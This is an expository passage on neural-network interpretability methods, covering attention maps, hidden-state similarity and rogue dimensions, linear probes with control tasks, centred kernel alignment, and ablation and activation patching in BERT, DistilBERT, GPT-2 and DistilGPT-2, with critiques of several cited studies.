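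That warning is useful, although Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for how structured the altered maps looked. Their claim that tokens lose their identity is too strong. Brunner and colleagues also found that BERT's later hidden states moved away from the original embeddings, but a linear transformation trained on other sentences still identified the right word for 93% of tokens in the last layer. A token's word can therefore be identified from its hidden state even when that state also contains a lot of information from other words.

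So a large weight on "loved" in DistilBERT's last layer means that the head drew on the hidden state at that position. That state probably still identifies the word, but the head may have used the contrast with "Thin plot", which an earlier layer could have added to the state. First-layer maps are safer to interpret in terms of words, because the vectors there depend only on each word and its position.

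Clark and colleagues scored the heads against hand-labelled sentences, so their grammar results avoid part of this problem, but a high score does not show that BERT needs the head.

### Uses that survive the criticism

Attention maps can still show where information could flow. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.001 and the token's value vector has a length of 2, the token adds at most 0.002 to that head's output. A tiny weight on a value vector of known length therefore rules out a large direct contribution through that head, but the token's information may still arrive through another head or through another token that received it in an earlier layer. We can conclude less from a large weight, because the value vector may be short or later layers may not use what the head adds.

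Attention weights can also still be used for prediction, which does not require an explanation. If attention entropy helps a classifier identify wrong answers on new texts, it is useful whether or not it reflects what caused the errors. Singh (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, warning that seeing the weights is not the same as having a faithful causal explanation.

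Finally, attention maps can suggest hypotheses, which is useful because a researcher can't investigate every possible role for all of DistilBERT's heads. Suppose one head regularly attends from "loved" to "but" in reviews that turn from criticism to praise. The head may help the classifier give more importance to what follows "but". If so, disabling it should lower the positive score for these reviews and have little effect on reviews without such a turn. Ablation and activation patching can test that prediction. If the score does not change, the classifier did not depend on the pattern, even though the pattern was real.

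## Comparing activations across texts and across models

An attention map shows which positions a head drew on, whereas a hidden state holds the result of everything the network has computed for a token so far. Researchers compare hidden states to see whether DistilBERT represents two texts differently. They also compare how two models, such as BERT and DistilBERT, represent the same texts. Comparing the 300th number of one hidden state with the 300th number of another makes sense within one model but usually not between two, because each model's own training determines what its 768 numbers represent.

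### Choosing a layer and one vector per text

DistilBERT produces 200 hidden-state vectors after each layer for a 200-token text, so a researcher comparing whole texts has to pick a layer and reduce its vectors to one.

Two texts' embeddings differ mostly because the texts use different words. Later layers add context, and in a fine-tuned model the last ones also reflect the task. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) compared [CLS] vectors before and after fine-tuning. In the top few layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, the fine-tuned vectors did not resemble those from any layer of the original model. Testing all six DistilBERT layers multiplies the number of tests by six, so it is best to choose one layer in advance.

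For the fine-tuned film-review classifier, the final-layer [CLS] vector is the natural choice to represent a text because the classifier computes its label from that vector. A frozen DistilBERT was not trained to summarise a text in its [CLS] vector, so researchers more often use *mean pooling*, which averages the hidden states of all tokens except [PAD].

Mean pooling again makes comparisons depend on text length. In a long text, chance differences between tokens largely cancel out, so its average lies closer to the average of all texts. If the tokens varied independently, quadrupling a text's length would halve that distance. Two long replies can therefore seem more alike than two short ones, regardless of topic.

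The choice of pooling can reverse a conclusion. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested ten sentences on unrelated subjects in Mamba, a language model that carries information in a running state instead of using attention. The final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, which made the sentences look identical, but with mean pooling the average was 0.453. Averaging can also hide differences. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), clusters visible among individual tokens in three model families disappeared when the tokens of each sentence were averaged.

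### Distance and cosine similarity

The two usual measures of how far apart two vectors u and v lie are the Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity:

distance(u, v) = √Σₖ (uₖ − vₖ)²

cosine(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. Cosine similarity depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, although the distance between them is 5.

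Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can both depend almost entirely on a few large numbers. The cosine of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first number, the vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. The distance is √2 in both cases because the first numbers are equal. If the second vector were (14, 0, 1) instead, the squared distance would be 18, and the first number would account for 16 of it.

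Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a single dimension can supply most of the average cosine similarity between hidden states. They call such dimensions *rogue dimensions*. They formed 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia and calculated how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the cosine. In the second-last layer of BERT, the average cosine was 0.51, and one dimension supplied 88% of it. In two layers of XLNet, another model of the period, one dimension supplied more than 99%.

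A dimension that is large but nearly constant raises every cosine by a similar amount, which matters little if a researcher only wants to rank pairs by similarity. A dimension that varies a lot also changes the ranking. To distinguish these cases, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimension that contributed most and calculated how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, so the similarity rankings with and without that one dimension, out of 768, were almost unrelated.

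The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, which holds the [CLS] token in DistilBERT. If generator A writes shorter sentences than generator B, the extra full stops alone could shift A's average hidden state along a rogue dimension.

DistilBERT also has outlier dimensions. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned it on five tasks, four times each, and counted the dimensions whose variance was at least five times the average. They found 24 in total, and the four most common were the same as BERT's. Some newer models also have large activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) recorded values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

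These dimensions can carry information that a task depends on, so deleting them as noise would be a mistake. Rudman and colleagues classified film reviews by applying a threshold to the dimension with the highest variance. This was right 91.7% of the time in a fine-tuned GPT-2, compared with 91.8% for the whole model, but only 54.4% of the time in DistilBERT, compared with 90.1%. The highest-variance dimension therefore contains nearly all of what the classifier needs in GPT-2, but little of it in DistilBERT.

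### Centring, standardising and a random-pair baseline

The simplest remedy is *centring*, which subtracts the average vector of a reference set from every vector. If the average is (10, 0, 0), the two vectors above become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0. The reference set has to be large, because centring two vectors on their own average makes them exact opposites, with a cosine of −1 however similar they were. Both generators also need the same reference set, because centring each generator's texts separately would remove any difference between their averages, which may be what the researcher is looking for.

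*Standardising* also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that none can dominate through its variance. Timkey and van Schijndel tested both methods by comparing the cosines between words with people's similarity ratings. Centring improved the agreement in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions still varied too much. Standardising worked best overall, improving on the original vectors everywhere except in BERT's early layers. The last layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning badly, now did about as well as the middle ones. However, standardising gives a dimension that hardly varies, and may be mostly noise, as much weight as any other. Replacing the numbers in each vector with their ranks is a milder alternative that needs no reference set.

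Even after these corrections, a cosine means little without a baseline. If random pairs of texts average 0.90, a cosine of 0.92 between two replies is unremarkable. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) used the average cosine between randomly chosen words as its baseline, which was about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and close to 1 in its last layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of baseline for mean-pooled vectors, with 10,000 random pairs per layer. It also divided the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. This ratio is close to 1 when all the vectors share a dominant direction. For example, it is 0.998 for the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1).

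When comparing generators A and B, the researcher should also sample two replies from A to each prompt as another baseline, because replies to the same prompt share a topic and will be more alike than random texts. If A's replies differ from each other as much as they differ from B's, the activations do not show a difference between the generators.

### Ranking tokens by the length of their hidden states

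Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, propose an even simpler use of hidden states. They measure the length of each token's vector after layer 8 of BERT and treat it as the token's importance. They argue that attention weights highlight punctuation, whereas length picks out the words that carry meaning. Their own figures do not support this:

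| "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" | Length | "Who is the president of France?" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| who | 21.00 | who | 20.97 |
| is | 20.81 | is | 20.65 |
| the | 20.36 | the | 20.30 |
| prime | 21.98 | | |
| minister | 21.41 | president | 21.08 |
| of | 21.38 | of | 20.91 |
| Canada | 21.40 | France | 20.99 |
| ? | 10.91 | ? | 21.05 |

The two questions are nearly identical, but the question mark has the lowest value of these tokens in one and the second highest in the other. "Of" scores about as high as "minister" and "Canada". The values for all the words in both questions lie between 20.3 and 22.0, so the ranking depends on very small differences. Ghosh and colleagues call the question mark "the pivotal element of inquiry" in the question where it ranks second, but a similar explanation could be found for any ranking.

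A third table in the paper also gives layer-8 lengths for the Canada question, but the values differ. The question mark's length is now 19.8, and "of" has a greater length than both "prime" and "minister". A frozen model with dropout switched off should give the same numbers every time, so at least one of the tables contains an error or comes from a different set-up.

The length of a token's hidden-state vector is a poor measure of the token's importance in BERT because of how the vector is computed. Each layer ends with layer normalisation, as in DistilBERT. This step first gives every token's vector a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and therefore the same length, √768, or 27.7. It then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor and adds a learned offset, both identical for all tokens. After this, tokens differ in length only because their large values fall in different dimensions. For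 example, the four-dimensional vectors (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) both have a length of 2. If the learned factor is 3 for the first dimension and 1 for the rest, their lengths become 3.46 and 4.47. *BERT Busters* (2021) attributes BERT's outlier dimensions to unusually large factors and offsets, so a vector may be long simply because it has a large value in one of those dimensions.

Ghosh and colleagues also report that the highest-scoring quarter of tokens accounts for 76% of the change when a sentence is altered. This figure is an illustration, not a measurement, because they introduce the numbers behind it with the word "Suppose". It also covers two of six tokens, which is a third rather than a quarter.

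Their other measure, the Euclidean distance between the hidden states at the same position in two sentences, is more useful. Between "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" and "Enjoying a beautiful walk at the beach!", the distances were 17.8 and 15.8 for the two changed nouns. They were 8.9 and 7.1 for the unchanged words "at" and "beautiful", and only 0.1 for [SEP]. The distances show how far the effect of a changed word spreads through its context, but the method requires sentences whose tokens line up one to one.

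### Directions and linear probes

With many texts from each generator, a researcher can look for a direction that separates one generator's texts from the other's. The simplest is the *difference of means*, which is the average vector of generator A's texts minus the average vector of B's. The dot product of this direction with a new text's vector gives a score that should be higher for A's texts.

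The texts used to compute the direction can't also be used to test it. Suppose A and B are the same generator, there are 100 texts from each, and the 768 dimensions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. By chance, the two averages will be about √(768 × 2/100) = 3.9 apart. Along the line between them, the two sets of texts will differ by an average of 3.9 standard deviations, which looks like an almost perfect separation but vanishes on new texts. Real dimensions are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

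A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead. For a hidden state h, it estimates the probability that A wrote the text as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where training chooses the 768 weights in w and the constant b. Unlike the difference of means, a probe can allow for dimensions that rise and fall together. It is also more flexible: with 769 adjustable numbers, it can separate any 769 vectors perfectly, whatever labels they have, unless the vectors happen to line up in a special way. A perfect score on 200 training texts is therefore no evidence of anything.

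If a probe performs well on new texts, the hidden states contain the information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. For example, a probe might distinguish British from American reviews using the film-review classifier's hidden states, because "colour" and "color" have different tokens. The classifier could still give both reviews the same label. The probe learned to extract the spelling by training on labels that the classifier never received. A linear probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the network may store it in a nonlinear form that the probe can't detect.

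### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a recurrent network that preceded BERT. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every context, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

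| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict the real tags equally well, but the large network could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. On a task about grammatical links between words, a network of this size scored slightly higher on random answers (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

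Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. The linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps with tagging even if the layer represents grammar less well.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible probe for that task just memorises each word's tag. High selectivity therefore rules out only one shortcut, memorising words, and a probe could still rely on others. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Even if the representation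 does encode the property, it may not affect the model's output.

The control should test for the shortcut that a probe could use in a particular study. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they were detecting something besides position.

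A probe trained to tell two generators' texts apart can use topic and length as shortcuts. Training the probe on random labels, with all replies to a prompt sharing one label, shows how easily it can memorise topics. Training it on generator labels shuffled among replies of similar length shows how well it does when length is the only remaining clue.

### An interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the texts scoring highest on a direction or a single dimension can mislead researchers about its meaning. They passed 624,712 sentences from four collections through a frozen BERT and recorded the last [CLS] vector of each.

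In Quora questions, the sentences with the highest values in dimension 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each collection alone suggested a clear meaning for the dimension, but the three meanings have nothing in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single dimensions but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were real. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a clear pattern is not evidence that BERT uses a dimension to represent anything in particular. Dimensions had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the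 four collections.

This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be close together and to share a topic or form. A linear classifier also told the four collections apart with high accuracy, confirming that they occupy largely separate regions. The sentences furthest in a given direction therefore come from a different neighbourhood in each collection.

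Some directions had a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along a dimension. They did for 27.0% of word-dimension pairs in novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia collections. For 5.9% of pairs, the trend was the same in both. That figure would be about 3% if the two collections were unrelated, so there is some agreement, but most of the trends held in only one collection.

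A difference-of-means direction can produce the same illusion. If it separates two generators' answers about cooking and its highest-scoring texts sound friendly, it may seem to represent a friendly tone. Before accepting that interpretation, the researcher should check whether the direction also separates the generators' answers about law, and whether the highest-scoring answers there still sound friendly.

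### Comparing two models with CKA

Raw activations are not comparable between models, even if the models have the same number of dimensions. In *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) averaged the final hidden-state activations of six models. They obtained 0.33 for GPT-2, −0.01 for BERT and −1.84 for BLOOM, and suggested that the models have different "activation calibration strategies". But a model's average depends on arbitrary features of its training, such as the offsets it learned, and does not show how the model represents a text.

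Their comparison of tasks is also flawed, because their formula adds up the attention entropy of all the tokens without dividing by the number of tokens, so longer prompts score higher. They report that mathematical prompts score highest, which they take as a sign of computational complexity, and that scientific prompts score lowest. Each category has only two prompts. One of the mathematical prompts is a word problem about a train, while one of the scientific prompts is just "Explain photosynthesis."

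A sounder approach is to compare relations between texts. If BERT represents two reviews as similar and a third as different, DistilBERT may do the same even if its individual numbers have other meanings. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced a measure based on this idea, *centred kernel alignment* or CKA. Let X be a table with one row per text and one column per dimension of the first model, and Y the corresponding table for the second model, with the texts in the same order. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

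CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in a table. An equivalent calculation takes the dot product of every pair of texts in each model, which gives two n-by-n tables, and computes the cosine similarity between the tables. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the models can have different numbers of dimensions.

For example, suppose one model represents three texts by the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and the other represents them by −2, 1 and 1. Then YᵀX is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, XᵀX is 2 and YᵀY is 6, so CKA is 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75. With one dimension per model, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.

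Rotating all of a model's vectors or multiplying them by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some dimensions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately, because they proved that a measure which ignores all such stretching gives the same score to any two representations with at least as many dimensions as texts. DistilBERT has 768 dimensions, so such a measure would be useless for a few hundred texts. In tests on image networks that differed only in their random starting points, CKA correctly matched each layer with its counterpart, while earlier measures failed.

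### The debiased version

Ordinary CKA gives high scores to unrelated data when there are few texts. In the two n-by-n tables, the diagonal holds the dot product of each text with itself. These values are always positive and usually large, so the diagonals of the two tables agree even if nothing else does. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of random data. When both models have 768 dimensions and there are N texts, it simplifies to

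CKA ≈ 768 / (768 + N + 1)

This gives a chance-level CKA of 0.88 for 100 texts, 0.43 for 1,000 and 0.07 for 10,000. A CKA of 0.88 between BERT and another model on 100 texts may therefore be due to chance. Real hidden states don't vary equally in all 768 dimensions, so their chance level is usually lower, but it can still be calculated. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicted it for several families of language models and then measured it by shuffling the data. The predictions were typically off by less than 0.1%.

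*Debiased* CKA removes the problem by setting the diagonals to zero and adjusting the centring to match. If aᵢⱼ is the dot product of texts i and j, the new entry for two different texts is

ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole table, both without the diagonal. The score is again the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is close to 0 for unrelated data and can be slightly negative.

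Murphy and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased CKA on image networks and recordings of people's brain activity. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA hardly fell, while debiased CKA dropped to about zero. Shuffling the texts of one model is an equally good check for language models and takes only a few lines of code.

### Where CKA fails

Debiased CKA is still sensitive to outliers. Suppose two models each represent 100 texts by one number per text. Both put the same two texts at 100 and the others at 1 or −1, with no relation between the models' values for those 98. CKA is about 0.99 and debiased CKA about 0.98, because the two outliers dominate the dot products. In real data, the outliers might be two replies that consist mostly of code. Moving a few texts in one model can also lower the score sharply, even if all the others stay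 where they were. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) therefore recommends measures that depend only on the order of similarities, such as which of two texts is closer to a third.

Rogue dimensions cause a related problem because their very large variance makes them contribute most to the dot products. Standardising would fix this, but Kornblith and colleagues argue that the sizes of the main directions are meaningful because separately trained networks tend to share them. Reporting CKA both with and without standardising at least shows whether the result depends on a few dimensions.

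More basically, CKA does not measure what the models do. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models to have a low CKA with one another. The training changed the arrangement of the hidden states enough to lower the scores, but the models' outputs remained very similar. High scores can also mislead. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared all 91 pairs of 14 language models and describes models with similar representations but different reasoning.

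### GPT-2 and its distilled version

The closest evidence on how distillation changes a model's internals comes from two decoders. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student that started from every second layer of GPT-2, much as DistilBERT started from BERT. They used debiased CKA to compare the models' mean-pooled activations on 1,000 simple stories.

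Comparing a student model with its teacher requires choosing which layers to pair. *Same-index* matching pairs the student's sixth layer with the teacher's sixth. *Proportional* matching pairs layers at the same relative depth, so the student's last layer goes with the teacher's last.

| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Same-index | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, average | 0.752 | 0.921 |
| CKA, late layers | 0.314 | 0.790 |
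| Cosine similarity of attention maps, average | 0.631 | 0.894 |

The student has evidently compressed the teacher's 12 steps into six instead of stopping halfway. However, the same-index CKA covers only three pairs of layers, compared with six for proportional matching. The formula for the proportional pairs also gives slightly different teacher layers from those listed in the text. These problems are too small to explain the gap between 0.314 and 0.790.

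Proportional matching would pair DistilBERT's layer 1 with BERT's layer 2, DistilBERT's layer 2 with BERT's layer 4, and so on up to layers 6 and 12. A researcher could instead report the scores for all 72 pairs of layers. Picking the best match for each DistilBERT layer after seeing the scores is riskier, because the highest of 12 scores will be high partly by chance. The shuffled baseline then has to use the highest of 12 scores as well.

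The attention score of 0.894 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because attention weights are never negative and so even unrelated maps have a cosine above zero. For example, if one head splits a token's attention across three tokens as 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and another splits it as 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the two rows have a cosine of 0.94, although the heads give the same weight only to the first token. Faumi and Sumanathilaka don't report the score for randomly paired heads, which would show how much of the 0.894 comes from shared patterns such as attending to the start of the text.

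A comparison of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 tested whether similar-looking heads do the same job. In one task, the models had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 relies on "name-mover" heads, which are in its last layers and attend to the name that should come next.

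Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for the student head whose attention best matched each of the teacher's five name-mover heads. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.78. One student head was the best match for three of the five, but it did not keep their preference for the right name. Relative to the teacher head it matched at 0.65, its preference was −21%, so on balance it attended more to the wrong name. The table gives no valid figure for the match at 0.78. DistilGPT-2 fails the task, so it is not surprising that none of its heads does this job. Still, the result shows that a student head's attention map can correlate fairly highly with a teacher head's even when the student head has completely lost the teacher head's function.

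In the other task, the models continued sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1804 to the year 18", where any sensible ending is above 04. DistilGPT-2 got 87.3% right, not far below GPT-2's 94.0%. A head in its fifth layer had almost the same attention pattern as an important head in GPT-2's tenth layer, with an average correlation of 0.945. The two layers are at roughly the same relative depth in their models. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that GPT-2's mechanism moved to an earlier layer in DistilGPT-2.

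That is plausible, because the student can do the task and the components that contribute most directly to its answer are in the same layer. But the evidence for this head is still a resemblance between attention patterns. They replaced activations in two heads in the first two layers, but not in the head that supposedly moved. They acknowledge that they have not traced the whole mechanism in DistilGPT-2.

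## Testing an interpretation by changing the model's internals

Attention maps, probes and similarity scores all describe a network without altering it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls such methods observation-based and contrasts them with intervention-based methods, which change part of a network and record the effect on its output. The DistilGPT-2 head whose attention closely matched that of a GPT-2 head may or may not do the same job. A researcher could find out more by disabling the DistilGPT-2 head and checking whether the answers get worse.

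### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value. To ablate the fifth head in a DistilBERT layer, a researcher overwrites numbers 257 to 320 in every token's row of joined head outputs. This has to happen before the layer multiplies the row by the output table, because each of the 768 resulting numbers mixes contributions from all 12 heads.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that overwrote the numbers after the multiplication, and measured how much this changed the results in GPT-2. The model was given a list of four words followed by the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty method had a correlation of only 0.057 with those measured with the correct one. None of the five heads that the faulty method ranked as most important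 were in the correct method's top five. The faulty program ran without an error message and produced a plausible ranking.

The result also depends on the replacement value. *Zero ablation* sets the head's output to zero, which can be far from its usual values. Suppose one number in that output is always between 4.8 and 5.2. The later layers were trained with values near 5, so changing the number to zero may change the label even though the number barely varies between texts. *Mean ablation* would replace it with 5.0, its average over many texts, and remove only the small variation.

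An average can also be a value that never occurs, such as 0 for a number that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. *Resample ablation* avoids this by replacing the head's output with its output on another text chosen at random. The result then depends on which text is chosen, so it makes sense to average the results over several draws.

DistilBERT's layer normalisation complicates ablation, because removing one contribution rescales everything that remains. For example, the vector (3, −3, 1, −1) has a standard deviation of 2.24, so normalisation turns its third number into 0.45. If ablating a head reduces the vector to (1, −1, 1, −1), the third number is 1 after normalisation, more than double its previous value, although the head contributed nothing to it.

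### Activation patching step by step

Ablation removes everything a component contributes. Activation patching is a narrower test that replaces an activation from one text with the corresponding activation from a similar text. The researcher chooses a *clean* text, on which the model behaves as expected, and a *corrupted* text that differs from it in one respect.

For a masked word, the pair might be "The capital of France is [MASK]." and "The capital of Italy is [MASK]." The measure is a logit difference, the raw score for "paris" minus the raw score for "rome". For the film-review classifier, the pair might be "Thin plot, but I loved every minute" and the same sentence with "hated". The measure is then the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". The steps are the same in both cases:

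1. Run DistilBERT on the clean text, save its activations and record the logit difference. Suppose it is 2.0.
2. Run DistilBERT on the corrupted text and record the logit difference again. Suppose it is −1.0.
3. Run DistilBERT on the corrupted text once more, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value. The later layers compute their results from the changed value. Suppose the logit difference is now 0.5.

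The share of the difference that the patch restored is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In this example the recovery is (0.5 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.5, so patching this one activation restores half of the difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

The two texts need the same number of tokens, or the patch will put one word's activation in another word's place. *MechIR* (2025), a software toolkit for studying search models, therefore pads one text in each pair to the length of the other.

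A patching search in DistilBERT has to cover every token position, because changing "loved" to "hated" can affect every token's hidden state from the first layer onwards. A ten-token text has 60 hidden states to patch across the six layers, as well as 72 heads. In a decoder, the tokens before the changed word have the same activations in both runs, so patching them has no effect.

Some patches have a guaranteed result. For example, replacing the film-review classifier's final [CLS] hidden state always gives a recovery of 1, because the label scores depend only on that state. This patch is useful for testing the code, but we can't learn anything about the model from its result.

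The choice of texts determines what a patch can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence finds components that represent the language. Similarly, the "loved" and "hated" pair can't reveal a component that recognises film reviews, because both sentences are film reviews.

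### Sufficiency and necessity

Denoising patches a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the original behaviour. Noising patches a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, offers both and recommends zero ablation only when no contrasting text is available.

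The two tests can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third:

| How the output depends on A and B | Restoring A in the corrupted run | Corrupting A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The output fails |
| It needs either one | The output recovers | No effect, because B still works |

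Testing only for sufficiency would miss A in the first case, and testing only for necessity would miss it in the second.

A component can be sufficient to restore the right answer without producing it alone. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a unit in the next layer turns the combination into a prediction of "Prize". Restoring only the later unit brings back the right answer because its saved value already reflects the head's output. Corrupting the head in the clean run would show that the answer also depends on the head.

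*Path patching* sends a changed activation to only one chosen later component, while the others still receive the original value. This lets a researcher find out whether an early head influences the output directly or through a particular later head.

### Patching a search model built on DistilBERT

The most detailed patching experiments on a DistilBERT network use TAS-B, which is fine-tuned to score how relevant a document is to a search query. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) looked for the components that respond when a document repeats a word from the query. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they compared a document with "snowfall" added to the end with the same document with "a" added instead. They patched activations from the "snowfall" document into the model's run on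 the "a" document and measured how much of the difference in relevance score this restored.

One head in each of the first four layers had a large effect. Patching these four heads together restored more than the full difference, and ablating them lowered performance considerably. In the last two layers, the information moved to the [CLS] token, which TAS-B uses to compute its score.

Patching the third-layer head had a strong effect, even though the added word's attention in that head had shifted towards [SEP], which often means that a head is inactive. An attention map alone would therefore have been misleading. The patch replaced the head's output at every token, so the effect may have come from tokens other than the added word.

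Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, repeated the experiment and found that the original code put the filler word in the wrong place. When they moved the filler to the position described in the original paper, the fourth-layer head was no longer important, but the other three were. When they added the query word at the start of the document instead of the end, patching the same three heads had a negative effect. The heads evidently respond to repeated words, but their role depends on where the repetition occurs.

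The replication by van Marken and Petcu also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' explanation for a null result. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had removed a query word from documents and found no important heads. They suggested that the heads only amplify relevance that is already there. But van Marken and Petcu found that the word occurred in only about 10% of the documents, so the two texts in most pairs were identical.

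The recovery formula divides by zero when two texts are identical and becomes unstable when they barely differ. For example, if the clean score is 0.52 and the corrupted score is 0.50, an error of 0.01 changes the recovery by 50 percentage points. Van Marken and Petcu left this experiment out of their replication for that reason. It is better to discard pairs with a small difference before patching and to report how many were discarded.

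Another replication, *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025), reproduced most of the main results and found that some of the mechanisms also work in Spanish and Chinese. The broad finding about TAS-B is therefore fairly well supported, although the exact list of heads depended on the position of one filler word.

### Comparing BERT and DistilBERT by ablation

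Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, used ablation to test whether distilled models work the same way as their teachers. Their main experiments compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, but they also compared BERT with DistilBERT on 100 examples of a number-sequence task. Each example contains four consecutive numbers among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and the model has to supply the next number. They measured the difference between the logits of the correct number and the last number already in the text.

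Haskins and Adams inspected the attention maps of BERT and DistilBERT and paired heads that seemed to have the same role. One pair detects numbers, with each number attending to earlier ones. Another moves information about the numbers to the last token, where the model needs it. The number-detecting heads match only partially, because BERT's attends to all earlier numbers and DistilBERT's attends only to the number immediately before.

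For each feed-forward step, the researchers found the three directions in which activations varied most and calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' directions. They then ablated each component by replacing its activations with averages from corrupted examples.

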